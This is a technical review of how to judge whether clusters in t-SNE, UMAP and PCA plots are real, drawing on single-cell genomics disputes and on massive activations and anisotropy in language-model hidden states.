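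Ros and colleagues describe two other scores, *steadiness* and *cohesiveness*, which extend trustworthiness and continuity from single points to clusters. Steadiness is low when points grouped in the picture are not grouped in the data, and cohesiveness is low when points grouped in the data are separated in the picture. Steadiness is more relevant for checking an apparent cluster.

Ros and colleagues call their triangle method for empty regions the *Gap Index*. The distortion of a triangle is

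(share of area in the picture − share of area in the data) / (larger of the two shares)

A triangle that covers 30% of the picture but has only 10% of the total triangle area in the data scores 0.67, which means the projection has stretched it. A negative value means compression. Coloring the triangles by this value shows whether the projection widened the gap around an apparent cluster. An impostor's triangles all have nearly equal areas in the data, so the index should mark the wide gaps in its t-SNE plot as stretched, which trustworthiness can't do.

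Some scores also use class labels. *Neighborhood hit* is the average share of a point's nearest neighbors in the picture that have the same label as the point. The 83.78% that Rauber and colleagues reported for an untrained network is a neighborhood hit score. *Distance consistency* is the share of points that lie closer to the center of their own class than to the center of any other.

### The tables and viewers behind the advice

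Researchers have tested these methods and scores on labeled tables of very different sizes. Zhu and colleagues used the first three in this table, and Machado dos Reis (2026), in *Neural Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, used the other three:

| Data | Rows | Columns | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crabs | 200 | 5 | 4 |
| Wines | 178 | 13 | 3 |
| Olive oils | 572 | 8 | 9 |
| Spambase (emails) | Up to 5,000 | 57 | 2 |
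| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Up to 5,000 | 784 | 10 |
| Reuters (news) | Up to 5,000 | 5,000 | 6 |

The crabs dataset has 40 rows per column, while activations of width 4,096 from 500 prompts have about one row per eight columns, so advice that works for the crabs dataset may fail for the activations.

For *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices* (Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory, 2013), two people judged how well color-coded classes separated in 816 plots, made from 75 data sets with four projection methods. A two-dimensional scatterplot was often good enough. When it wasn't, trying another projection method was more promising than switching to an interactive three-dimensional plot, which rarely helped.

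This advice is useful for displaying known classes, but it offers little guidance on whether to believe a group that nobody had labeled. The judges rated how well the colors separated, not whether the classes were also separate in the data, so a projection that exaggerated the separation would have scored well.

Automatic measures of separation have had problems too. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* cites work from 2012 that found them unreliable for judging projections.

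*DumbleDR* (2021) predicts which projections people prefer and discusses whether viewers might choose attractive but false pictures. It expresses confidence that its participants would have caught any misleading picture, because they had expertise and could see thumbnails of the images behind the points. It also questions whether a projection can show meaningful clusters that the data lack. False clusters were already known to be possible because t-SNE can produce clumps from random noise, though those clumps have no labels or thumbnails that would make them look meaningful.

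### Misleading pictures that score well

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025) tried to build misleading pictures with high scores. They started from an ordinary projection and trained a neural network to predict how a point's score depends on its position in the picture. A second network copied the original projection for ten rounds of training, then moved the points to raise the predicted score. It also had to keep enough information in the picture to reconstruct the data. Machado dos Reis includes this work in his thesis.

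The results were often visibly broken, with many points squeezed into a corner. So the team added a short final step that spread the points out by treating links between them as springs. This step produced rings, dumbbells and other shapes that a reader could mistake for structure in the data.

They ran 480 experiments with six data sets, four projection methods, five choices of target score and four neighborhood sizes, and measured 17 scores each time. One experiment started from a picture of MNIST made with Isomap, a method that measures distance along paths between neighboring points. Trustworthiness had risen from 0.763 to 0.910 before the final step. In another experiment, a t-SNE picture of motion recordings collapsed toward a corner, but its trustworthiness fell by only 0.02.

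The altered MNIST picture's higher trustworthiness reflected a real improvement in keeping neighbors together, since the share of true neighbors also rose, from 0.15 to 0.29. But the correlation between distances in the data and in the picture fell from 0.77 to 0.59, and distance consistency fell from 0.49 to 0.27.

A good starting picture was harder to beat. For t-SNE on MNIST, the same procedure lowered trustworthiness from 0.951 to 0.935 and distance consistency from 0.80 to 0.52. A dumbbell made from the Isomap picture had a neighborhood hit of 0.425, just above the original's 0.419, but a ring made from the t-SNE picture scored 0.474, far below the original's 0.855. Someone who had both versions would have noticed the ring's low score, but a researcher with a single picture usually has no such comparison.

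Scores based on neighborhoods tended to rise together when the team targeted any one of them, so agreement among several adds little evidence. Stress and the correlations between distances tended to get worse at the same time. The team therefore recommends combining scores of different types. No single score reliably exposed the altered pictures. They conclude that a low score is a good reason to reject a picture, but a high score is not enough to trust it.

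Averaging can also hide a false cluster. Suppose a picture of 5,000 points contains one false cluster of 50, whose points each have a trustworthiness of 0.5, while all other points score 0.95. The overall score is 0.9455, which is barely lower than 0.95, so a claim about one cluster needs scores for the points in that cluster.

### Why labels are a poor stand-in for clusters

Neighborhood hit and distance consistency are high for any picture that separates the labels, even if the labels have nothing to do with distances in the data. Both scores can be perfect for random labels if the picture uses a direction fitted to them. A picture that preserves overall distances can also score badly, because it has to mix two groups that differ in only one of thousands of coordinates.

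Machado dos Reis's method ShaRP uses class labels, or groups from a clustering algorithm, and draws each group in a shape the user chooses. On the Reuters data, the version that draws ellipses has a neighborhood hit of 0.96, which means that nearly all neighbors in the picture share a class. But its trustworthiness is 0.55, which means that those neighbors are hardly closer in the data than random points would be.

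Labels also don't record the shape of a class, so neighborhood hit can be perfect whether a class is drawn as a ring or a filled ellipse. COIL20 contains photographs of 20 objects, each turned through a full circle. t-SNE, UMAP and Isomap draw many of the objects as rings, while ShaRP draws filled ellipses. One would expect rings, because a full turn brings an object back to where it started. Machado dos Reis doubts that the rings are in the data, partly because PCA doesn't show them, but a single PCA plane has little chance of showing 20 rings that lie in different directions.

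When expected groups are missing from a picture, the projection may have lost them, or the labels may not match any clusters in the data. Van der Hoorn and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by checking the neighbor relations that t-SNE or UMAP computes before drawing the picture. Their *precision* is the share of a point's neighbor weight that goes to points with the same label, and their *recall* measures how much of its class a point is connected to. If the groups are missing from these relations, rearranging the points won't recover them, but if they are present there and missing from the picture, the drawing step has lost them.

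This check still can't measure how far apart the groups are. t-SNE computes the same neighbor weights for an impostor as for the original data, so precision and recall are identical for both, even when the impostor is barely clustered.

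## Single-cell genomics: the dispute over whether t-SNE and UMAP maps can be trusted

The choice of score is central to a dispute in single-cell genomics, where researchers use t-SNE and UMAP to look for types of cells. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that these maps distort the data so badly that biologists shouldn't use them to explore it. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied that Chari and Pachter had used the wrong scores.

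A single-cell data set is a table in which each row is a cell, each column is a gene, and each entry is the number of that gene's RNA molecules that sequencing detected in the cell. A typical table has thousands or tens of thousands of rows and columns.

Like a table of activations, such a table has many rows, thousands of coordinates and few independent labels, since the names of cell types often come from clustering the same data. Biologists usually reduce the table to a few dozen principal components and then run t-SNE or UMAP. A 2019 tutorial, *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis*, recommended UMAP for exploring data without a particular biological question. Popular packages such as Scanpy and Seurat include both methods, which remain controversial according to *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*.

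### Lost neighbors and stretched distances

Chari and Pachter tested maps of data from several sources, including mouse neurons, mouse embryos and cultured stem cells. For each cell, they listed its 30 nearest neighbors in the table of the most variable genes and its 30 nearest on the map. They compared the two lists by Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, and a distance of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 30 neighbors appear on both lists.

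The maps also distorted the relations between cell types. When Chari and Pachter ranked the types by their distance from one another, the rankings on the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in gene space. They also found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight embryo cells in which every cell was equally far from the others. This distance was small in some groups and large in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds in the same way. Across their distance tests, mapping increased the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within a group by a factor of 4 to 200.

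Some distortion is unavoidable, because at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from each other. But eight points can be arranged in a plane, with seven surrounding the eighth, so that the longest distance between any two is only about 2.2 times the shortest. The restriction to two dimensions therefore doesn't fully explain the distortion in such small groups, although a map also has to fit all the other cells.

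Chari and Pachter write that preserving the distances between 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. This overstates the theory, because 1,842 is the value of 8 ln(*n*)/ε² for *n* = 10,000 and ε = 0.2, which is enough dimensions for any data set of that size. Some data sets do need a number of that order, but 10,000 points on a flat sheet need only two.

### Maps that gave the wrong answer

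Chari and Pachter could check whether some maps were right, and these cases are more relevant to apparent clusters. Biologists often combine data from several experiments, use software to remove technical differences, and look at a map to see whether the cells now mix. Chari and Pachter measured mixing directly, as the share of each cell's neighbors that came from the same experimental condition.

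In one example, they combined data from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus. With one kind of preprocessing, the two sets of cells were well mixed in gene space but looked more separate on the map. With another, populations that were completely unmixed in gene space looked well mixed on the map. In a second example, two programs had merged data on pancreas cells about equally well, but UMAP made one result look mixed and the other unmixed.

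They also placed uniformly random points on a UMAP map already fitted to real cells, and the points took on a structure like that of the cells. So when researchers place new activations on an existing UMAP map, as Ning and colleagues did with 500,000, seeing the same islands again doesn't confirm that they are real.

Colored cluster labels can also give false reassurance. Scanpy and Seurat find clusters using a graph of nearest neighbors, and they pass the same graph to the program that draws the map. A match between the colors and the islands may only mean that two programs processed the same graph in similar ways.

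### An elephant made of cells

Chari and Pachter then trained a neural network, named Picasso, to arrange cells in any outline they chose while roughly preserving the distances between them. They drew three mouse data sets in the shape of an elephant. Unlike the method behind the made-up scatterplot of colon cancer samples, Picasso doesn't require more coordinates than points, because it can transform the data nonlinearly.

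Chari and Pachter scored the elephant-shaped maps with two correlations. One compares the distances between cell types in gene space with those in the map, and the other does the same for the spread within each type. The elephants scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on distances between types and better on the spread within types. They concluded that the properties people read off such maps are arbitrary.

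Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison and got the same scores. PCA did best on both correlations, even though its cell types overlapped heavily in the plot, so neither correlation measures whether a picture separates the types. Lause and colleagues therefore added four other scores:

| Score | What it measures | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor accuracy | How often a cell's 10 nearest neighbors on the map have its type | Above 90% | Below 62% |
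| Neighbor recall | Share of a cell's 10 nearest neighbors in gene space that the map keeps | Above 15% | Below 5% |
| Silhouette score | How compact and separate the types are on the map | More than 0.3 higher | |
| Adjusted mutual information | How well clusters found on the map match the types, corrected for chance | More than 0.25 higher | |

Accuracy can be high when recall is low. If a map replaces eight of a cell's ten nearest neighbors with other cells of the same type, its recall is 20% but its accuracy is 100%. A reader can still use the map to identify the cell's type, but will be mostly wrong about which cells are most similar to it.

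The cell-type labels came from clustering, so they might favor maps that behave like clustering algorithms. Lause and colleagues therefore used one of the embryo data sets to simulate cells whose true classes they knew. Only t-SNE and UMAP separated these classes.

The simulation is good evidence that the maps can show real groups, but it doesn't measure how often they show false ones. Accuracy can also be high when there are no gaps between groups. If cells lay along a continuous line and a biologist cut it into five labeled segments, nearly every cell would have neighbors with its own label.

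The silhouette scores, which were much higher on the maps than in gene space, are weaker evidence. Lause and colleagues suggest that high-dimensional distances may not be worth preserving, but t-SNE would produce the same high score from Bergam and colleagues' impostor data, which has far weaker clusters.

### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Lause and colleagues found that t-SNE and UMAP had a nearest-neighbor recall of 15% to 40%, equivalent to a Jaccard distance of about 0.92 to 0.75. This is consistent with Chari and Pachter's figure of more than 0.7, although one team used 10 neighbors and the other 30. Both sides also accept that the maps distort distances and advise against using the two-dimensional coordinates for further calculations.

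The two sides do disagree about the elephant-shaped map. Chari and Pachter wrote that it grouped cells of the same type distinctly and was about as faithful to the data as t-SNE and UMAP. The accuracy figures contradict this, so the elephant shows that two particular scores are inadequate, not that all maps are equally arbitrary.

A conflict over predicting cell types is harder to settle. Chari and Pachter predicted each cell's label from its 50 nearest neighbors and consistently did worse on two-dimensional maps than in higher dimensions. Lause and colleagues found that predictions from the maps were at least as accurate as those from gene space. The teams used different numbers of neighbors and mostly different data sets, so both results could be correct. Lause and colleagues replied only to the elephant and didn't address the examples of misleading mixing.

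Herring and Lister (2025), in *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention*, reject neighbor overlap as a measure of structure. They report in their conference abstract that UMAP and t-SNE do well on their own graph-based score and that arbitrary shapes do badly. This supports Lause and colleagues' view of the elephant, but a new score on which the maps do well should also be tested on data without clusters.

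The remaining disagreement is about what a map is for. Chari and Pachter think that a picture is useful for exploration only if the viewer knows which properties it preserves. Otherwise, the viewer has to explore the method's quirks along with the data. Lause and colleagues treat the map as a source of hypotheses that researchers must then test in the original data. If researchers do run those tests, a false cluster leads only to a wasted test.

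### Microscopes and maps

De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, largely agree with the reply by Lause and colleagues. Their review isn't neutral, because its 21 authors include Dmitry Kobak, a co-author of that reply, and Leland McInnes, a co-creator of UMAP. They compare low-dimensional pictures to microscopes when researchers use them for discovery, and to maps when researchers use them to present results. The team's own discoveries include clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. Such pictures can also expose mistakes in the data, such as duplicated samples or wrong labels.

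They say researchers should test every hypothesis independently and should not base definitive claims on a two- or three-dimensional picture. Researchers should also report the range of methods and settings they tried, which would help readers recognize a picture that was chosen from many.

The review compares six projection methods on four data sets, one of which is closer to activations than cells are. It consists of paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each turned into a vector by a language model. Neighbors kept are the share of a point's 10 nearest neighbors that are still among its 10 nearest in the picture:

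| | Mouse brain cells | Wikipedia paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 23,822 | 485,859 |
| Coordinates before projection | 50 | 768 |
| Variance in the first two components | 49.1% | 6.6% |
| Neighbors kept by PCA | 2% | 0% |
| Neighbors kept by t-SNE | 46% | 26% |
| Neighbors kept by UMAP | 25% | 8% |
| Correlation of distances, PCA | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of distances, t-SNE | 0.45 | 0.27 |
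| Correlation of distances, UMAP | 0.53 | 0.23 |

All three methods did worse on the paragraphs, but the comparison isn't even. De Bodt and colleagues had already reduced the cells from 3,000 selected genes to 50 principal components, which kept 62.6% of the variance. The first two components hold 49.1% of what was kept, or about 31% of the variance in the selected genes. There are also 20 times as many paragraphs as cells, and keeping the exact 10 nearest neighbors is harder when there are more candidates.

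t-SNE and UMAP still grouped the paragraphs into sensible topics, such as video games and mathematics. As with the cells, a point can lose most of its exact neighbors and stay among similar ones. PCA showed little useful structure, so the familiar advice to trust PCA for overall distances may not help much with text vectors.

Another data set contains cells from brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, at ages from 0 to 120 days. Two methods designed for continuous data showed the cells developing along a path. UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasized individual clusters and didn't show the path, so a researcher who saw only the t-SNE plot could have mistaken stages of development for distinct cell types.

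### Why misuse persists

Warnings about these maps go back years, but *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers still use them for unsuitable tasks. It reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, a field that builds interactive tools for studying data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

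Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbors, outliers and clusters. They define misuse as using the maps to judge distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters or the separation of labeled classes. By this definition, misuse continued after popular guides to t-SNE (2016) and UMAP (2019) were published. They counted papers that used a method for an unsuitable task, so the count doesn't show how many of the papers' conclusions were wrong.

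Their advice on outliers rests partly on a study in which people identified outliers more successfully with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA, but PCA did better than t-SNE on the fraud cases that Bergam and colleagues studied.

To learn why misuse persists, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a picture that was attractive or easy to interpret, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four had done so without understanding what the settings did. A map tuned this way is a searched view, and readers can't tell from the published picture how many others the researcher rejected.

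Social pressure also influenced the choice of method. Three of the 12 used UMAP because they feared reviewers would criticize a less familiar method, and some regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". Five followed recommendations from colleagues, and two asked a language model what to use.

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed eight experts on projection methods. Five blamed software that makes t-SNE and UMAP much easier to run than the alternatives. Two suspected that people are drawn to well-separated clusters. The samples are small, but they cast doubt on the assumption that researchers will treat a map as a hypothesis and test it.

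Software can make some of that testing easier. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a program that compares each cell's neighbors before and after projection and flags cells whose position on the map is unreliable. The program also helps users choose settings that produce fewer such cells. Like the trustworthiness score, this comparison can't detect exaggerated gaps.

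Researchers can also change the data slightly and redraw the map. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), duplicating outliers in a set of blood cells changed the clusters that t-SNE showed. Since copies add no new kinds of cell, a cluster that depends on them is suspect.

### Evidence from outside the map

The dispute settles that a t-SNE or UMAP plot of activations is a reason to look for a group in the full vectors, but not what would confirm that the group is meaningful. De Bodt and colleagues note that topological methods can check whether a loop in a picture exists in the original data, but that clusters still need a comparable check.

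Biologists often name clusters using *marker genes*, which earlier research has linked to particular cell types. Chari and Pachter recommend showing these genes' activity in a heat map, so that readers can see which genes distinguish the clusters. If a cluster contains cells with the known markers of a type of neuron, the evidence for the cluster's name comes partly from outside the data set.

Genes chosen because their activity differs between the new clusters are much weaker evidence. Clustering produces groups that differ even when the data have no gaps between them. If an algorithm splits normally distributed measurements of one gene in the middle, the averages of the two halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart. This difference would be highly significant in an ordinary test, although the data contain only one group.

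One of Chari and Pachter's data sets has labels that don't depend on gene activity. It contains mouse neural stem cells treated with 96 combinations of drugs, and a separate DNA barcode records which combination each cell received. Experiments can provide further evidence, for example by testing whether cells that a map puts in different groups also differ in their electrical activity.

Activation coordinates have no established markers. Sparse autoencoder features may have names, but they also come from activations, so they are not fully independent evidence. The closest equivalent of a barcode is a property assigned to each prompt before the network runs, such as its language. Researchers can also change an activation and observe the output, as Engels and colleagues did with the days of the week, which is usually much easier than altering a living cell.

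Even a reliable label can't rule out an input-driven cluster. If a laboratory treated all the cells for one drug combination on the same day, a gap between combinations could come from the day instead of the drugs.

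## Language-model hidden states: clusters made by a few large coordinates

Activations from a language model often form groups that have nothing to do with what the text means. The plots of GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B by Ning and colleagues show four patterns of this kind:

| Pattern | Source | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| First token much longer than the rest | Length of the vector | None |
| Progression from early to late layers | Layer | No first token, unit length, averages over passages or positions |
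| Attention outputs apart from MLP outputs | Component | No first token, averages over passages, with and without unit length |
| Waves in GPT-2, a tail and a cloud in LLaMa-7B | Position in the text | Unit length, averages over passages and layers |

Scaling to *unit length* divides each vector by its own length, so only its direction remains. Without this step, the late layers dominate the plot, because activations grow longer from layer to layer.

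Most of these PCA plots show averages instead of single activations. Averaging over 64 passages shrinks random differences between passages by a factor of about 8 but keeps the differences between layers, components and positions, so the gaps look wider than they would for individual tokens. The UMAP plots of attention and MLP outputs use individual vectors and show the same separation, which is good evidence that it exists but not of how wide it is.

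The progression by layer comes partly from the network's architecture. Each component adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*, so activations from neighboring layers share most of their content. A running total of random steps would also trace a smooth curve under PCA, like the random walks of Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein.

GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B show different position patterns. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, and these vectors form a helix that shows in all 15 pairs of the first six components. LLaMa-7B handles position inside attention. Its early positions form a tail that leads into a dense cloud, and the pattern disappears in the later components. Ning and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tail comes from the position encoding or from attention drawing on more and more earlier tokens.

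### Massive activations

The first token's hidden-state vector is long because of a few coordinates. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a *massive activation* as the value of one coordinate for one token whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

In LLaMA2-7B, coordinates 1415 and 2533 have very large values only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. At these tokens, coordinate 1415 averages about 2,557 and coordinate 2533 about −1,507, while the median magnitude is 0.2. The large values appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. LLaMA2-13B has large values only at the first token, and Mixtral-8x7B also has them at words such as "and" and "of".

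*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced the large values to one or two early blocks, where the MLP strongly amplifies any input that points in one particular direction. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, which pushes it toward that direction. The residual stream then carries the large values forward until a late block adds values of similar size and opposite sign. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether a token develops massive activations.

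*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes such values as present in every model examined so far. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found a few exceptions. By the definition above, 20 of 24 recent models or training checkpoints have massive activations. The peaks vary enormously:

| Model | Largest value | Median magnitude for the same token |
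|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the two 27-billion-parameter models are at opposite ends. Saving activations in the 16-bit format float16 could also corrupt the table before anything is plotted. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that values in Gemma 3 exceed the format's limit of 65,536 and turn into infinities.

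### How one coordinate takes over a PCA plot

Suppose activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, one with variance 10,000 and the rest with variance 1. The large coordinate accounts for 10,000/14,095, or about 71%, of the total variance, so PCA uses it as the first component. If that coordinate is 100 for half of the tokens and −100 for the other half, the plot shows two groups 200 units apart, each a few units wide.

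These groups are also separate in the full space, although they differ in only one coordinate. The typical distance is √(2 × 4,095) ≈ 90.5 within a group and √(2 × 4,095 + 200²) ≈ 219.5 between groups. This gives a silhouette score of 0.59, which is a reasonable cluster by the usual rule of thumb. Without that one coordinate the score is 0, so a researcher also needs to compute the score without the largest coordinates.

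Massive activations are rarer but larger. Suppose a passage of 2,048 tokens in LLaMA2-7B has two tokens with the values given above, and every other coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5, probably an overestimate. The two tokens then account for about 89% of the variance. A PCA plot would show them almost 3,000 units from the other 2,046 tokens, which would look like a single dot.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version for PCA without centering, the kind that Ning and colleagues used. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The first component then holds at least this share of the total:

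(M + αR) / (M + R)

Here α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first token's vector. Even if α is 0, a first-token vector 100 times as long as each of 2,047 others gives 10,000/12,047, or 83%.

They also tested the cause by removing what the first MLP in LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token. This kept the length of that token's activation vector within twice that of the others. Entropy, which here measures how evenly the activations spread over different directions, then stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

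### Coordinates that dominate similarity

Some coordinates are large for many tokens. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reported that activations occupy a narrow cone, and that two random words in GPT-2's last layer have a cosine similarity close to 1. Researchers call this uneven spread over directions *anisotropy*.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that a few coordinates cause most of it. They took 85,000 tokens from Wikipedia and split the average cosine similarity of random pairs into the contribution of each of 768 coordinates. They then removed the largest contributors and measured how well the new similarities predicted the old ones:

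| Model and layer | Share of average similarity from the top coordinate | Variation in similarity still explained without it | Same, without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In BERT's layer 11, removing one of the 768 coordinates almost completely changed which pairs of tokens counted as similar by cosine similarity, and Euclidean distance gave similar results. Cosine similarities from full vectors are therefore not automatically a safe check on a plot. For example, the similarities that Shao and colleagues reported between English and Chinese questions would be stronger evidence if they remained after removing the largest coordinates.

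One coordinate in XLNet's last layer averages 180, while the others average near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A constant value of 180 would push the similarity of any two tokens to about 0.99 without creating groups. Groups appear when the coordinate varies between kinds of token, and Timkey and van Schijndel found that it often does. In all four models, the coordinates that dominate similarity have distinctive values for full stops, the first token, or both.

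This can produce an input-driven cluster. Suppose a researcher plots the hidden state of the last token of each prompt, and the prompts about medicine end in a full stop while those about law end in a question mark. The plot might show two clear groups, but they could reflect only the punctuation.

Not every model has this problem to the same degree. Machina and Mercer, in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that large models of the Pythia family spread their activations evenly. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's activation vector is very long in Pythia 6.9B. Both results could be right, because a random sample of tokens contains few first tokens.

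### Clusters inside the cone

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional curved shapes in the activations of language models. They argued that the activations are spread evenly when viewed more locally, though not across the space as a whole. According to Timkey and van Schijndel, Cai and colleagues found the clusters after using PCA to reduce the space to three dimensions, a projection that a few large coordinates can dominate.

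Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, tested how evenly activations spread across directions within clusters. They used k-means to split the activations into 20 clusters, subtracted each cluster's average, and scored evenness from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.00005 to 0.26 for BERT and from 0.000003 to 0.60 for RoBERTa. For GPT-2 it stayed below 10⁻⁴⁰, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest the disagreement comes from cosine similarity, which can average near 0 even when the points lie close to a single line.

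Most of their clusters contained punctuation. They also found that verbs group slightly more by tense than by meaning. In BERT, two uses of a verb were on average 14.2 units apart if they had the same tense and different meanings, and 14.9 if they had different tenses and the same meaning.

### Is such a cluster an artifact?

When a large coordinate creates a group, the gap exists in the original activations, so the group is not a projection artifact. It is a subspace cluster along a direction whose values are so large that they also dominate distances over all *d* coordinates. The gap doesn't show whether the group plays a role in the model's computation.

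Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this for massive activations by changing them. When they set four values in LLaMA2-7B to 0, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%, close to guessing. When they instead set the values to their averages over many texts, accuracy didn't change. The model depends on these values but works just as well when they are constant, so they carry almost no information about the text.

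Timkey and van Schijndel found nearly the opposite in GPT-2 and XLNet, where removing the coordinates that dominate similarity barely changed the models' predictions. They removed coordinates in the last four layers, while Sun, Chen and colleagues changed massive activations where they first appear, so their change could affect many more layers. The two teams may also have studied different kinds of coordinates, because Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that are large for many tokens, and none of them contained massive activations. Either way, a coordinate's size doesn't reliably indicate how much the model depends on it.

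The distances in a raw PCA plot can also differ from those that affect the model's computation. Before an attention or MLP component reads an activation *h*, LLaMA and many other models rescale it to

√d · h / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of *h*. With 4,096 coordinates, a first token of length 3,000 and an ordinary token of length 30 both end up with length 64. The enormous gap disappears, but the group remains. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that after the early block has added the large values, the affected tokens have cosine similarities close to 1 with one another, even though they differed before.

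A researcher would therefore be right to conclude that the model represents first tokens in a special way. It would be a mistake, though, to use the width of the gap in the plot to measure how differently the model treats them, or to name the group after a topic.

### Preprocessing as a choice of view

Researchers can reduce the influence of large coordinates in several ways. *Centering* subtracts the average activation. *Standardizing* also divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation. The table shows what each step does to three patterns from the examples above:

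| Step | Same large value in every token | Two groups at 100 and −100 | Huge values in 2 of 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | Removes it | No change | Almost no change |
| Standardizing | Removes it | Silhouette score drops from 0.59 to 0.0002 | The two tokens end up only slightly farther away than others |
| Unit length | No change | No change | The two tokens are no longer far away but share a direction |
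| Centering, then removing the first component | Removes it | Removes the groups | Removes the huge values |

Centering changes cosine similarities but not the distances between points, so it can't remove groups. Scaling the vectors to unit length doesn't remove the two groups either, because the vectors already have nearly the same length.

When the large values are rare, standardizing can erase groupings among the other tokens. The two tokens raise the standard deviation of coordinate 1415 to about 80, and dividing by 80 leaves the other tokens with almost no variation in that coordinate. It is better to leave out such tokens before standardizing. Dropping only the first token, as Ning and colleagues usually did, may not be enough in models like LLaMA2-7B, where the first full stop or line break also has large values.

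Timkey and van Schijndel compared these steps by how well the resulting word similarities matched human ratings. Standardizing worked best, improving the match in all but the early layers of BERT. Centering helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also have very high variance. Removing the top seven components generally helped, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each value with its rank within the vector helped in every layer.

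Human ratings of word similarity can reasonably test whether a view reflects meaning, but they don't show which view is right for another question. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that a strictly even spread is incompatible with clusters, so forcing activations to spread evenly can remove real groups. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites earlier evidence that a more even spread doesn't necessarily improve clustering. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models* (2022) found that methods for evening out the spread didn't consistently improve results across models and tasks.

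Researchers should therefore treat raw, standardized and unit-length activations as different views. If a group appears only in the raw view, they should check which coordinates produce it. The separation between attention and MLP outputs appears in both the raw and unit-length views, but Ning and colleagues didn't try standardizing.

### How activations differ from ordinary tables

Activation coordinates rarely have names, unlike the columns of a table about wines or genes, and the choice of axes is partly arbitrary. In many models, rotating the whole space and adjusting the network's weights to match would leave the output unchanged. *finding the uncertainty vector in gpt2 scale transformers* notes that researchers often regard the coordinates as an arbitrary rotation for this reason, but describes one coordinate in a small model that behaves very differently from the rest.

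A rotation doesn't change distances, cosine similarities or PCA plots, but it does change the effect of standardizing. Suppose a rotation spreads the large coordinate from the earlier example evenly over all 4,096 coordinates. Every coordinate then has the same variance, about 3.4, so standardizing divides everything by the same number. The silhouette score stays at 0.59 instead of dropping to 0.0002. Standardizing removes the groups only if they line up with a coordinate. Whitening doesn't depend on the axes in this way.

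Rows are also less independent than in many tables. Ning and colleagues had about 5.8 million attention and MLP outputs from LLaMa-7B, all from 64 passages. Each token contributed 44 vectors, an attention output and an MLP output from each of 22 blocks. A group of thousands of points could therefore come from a single unusual passage.

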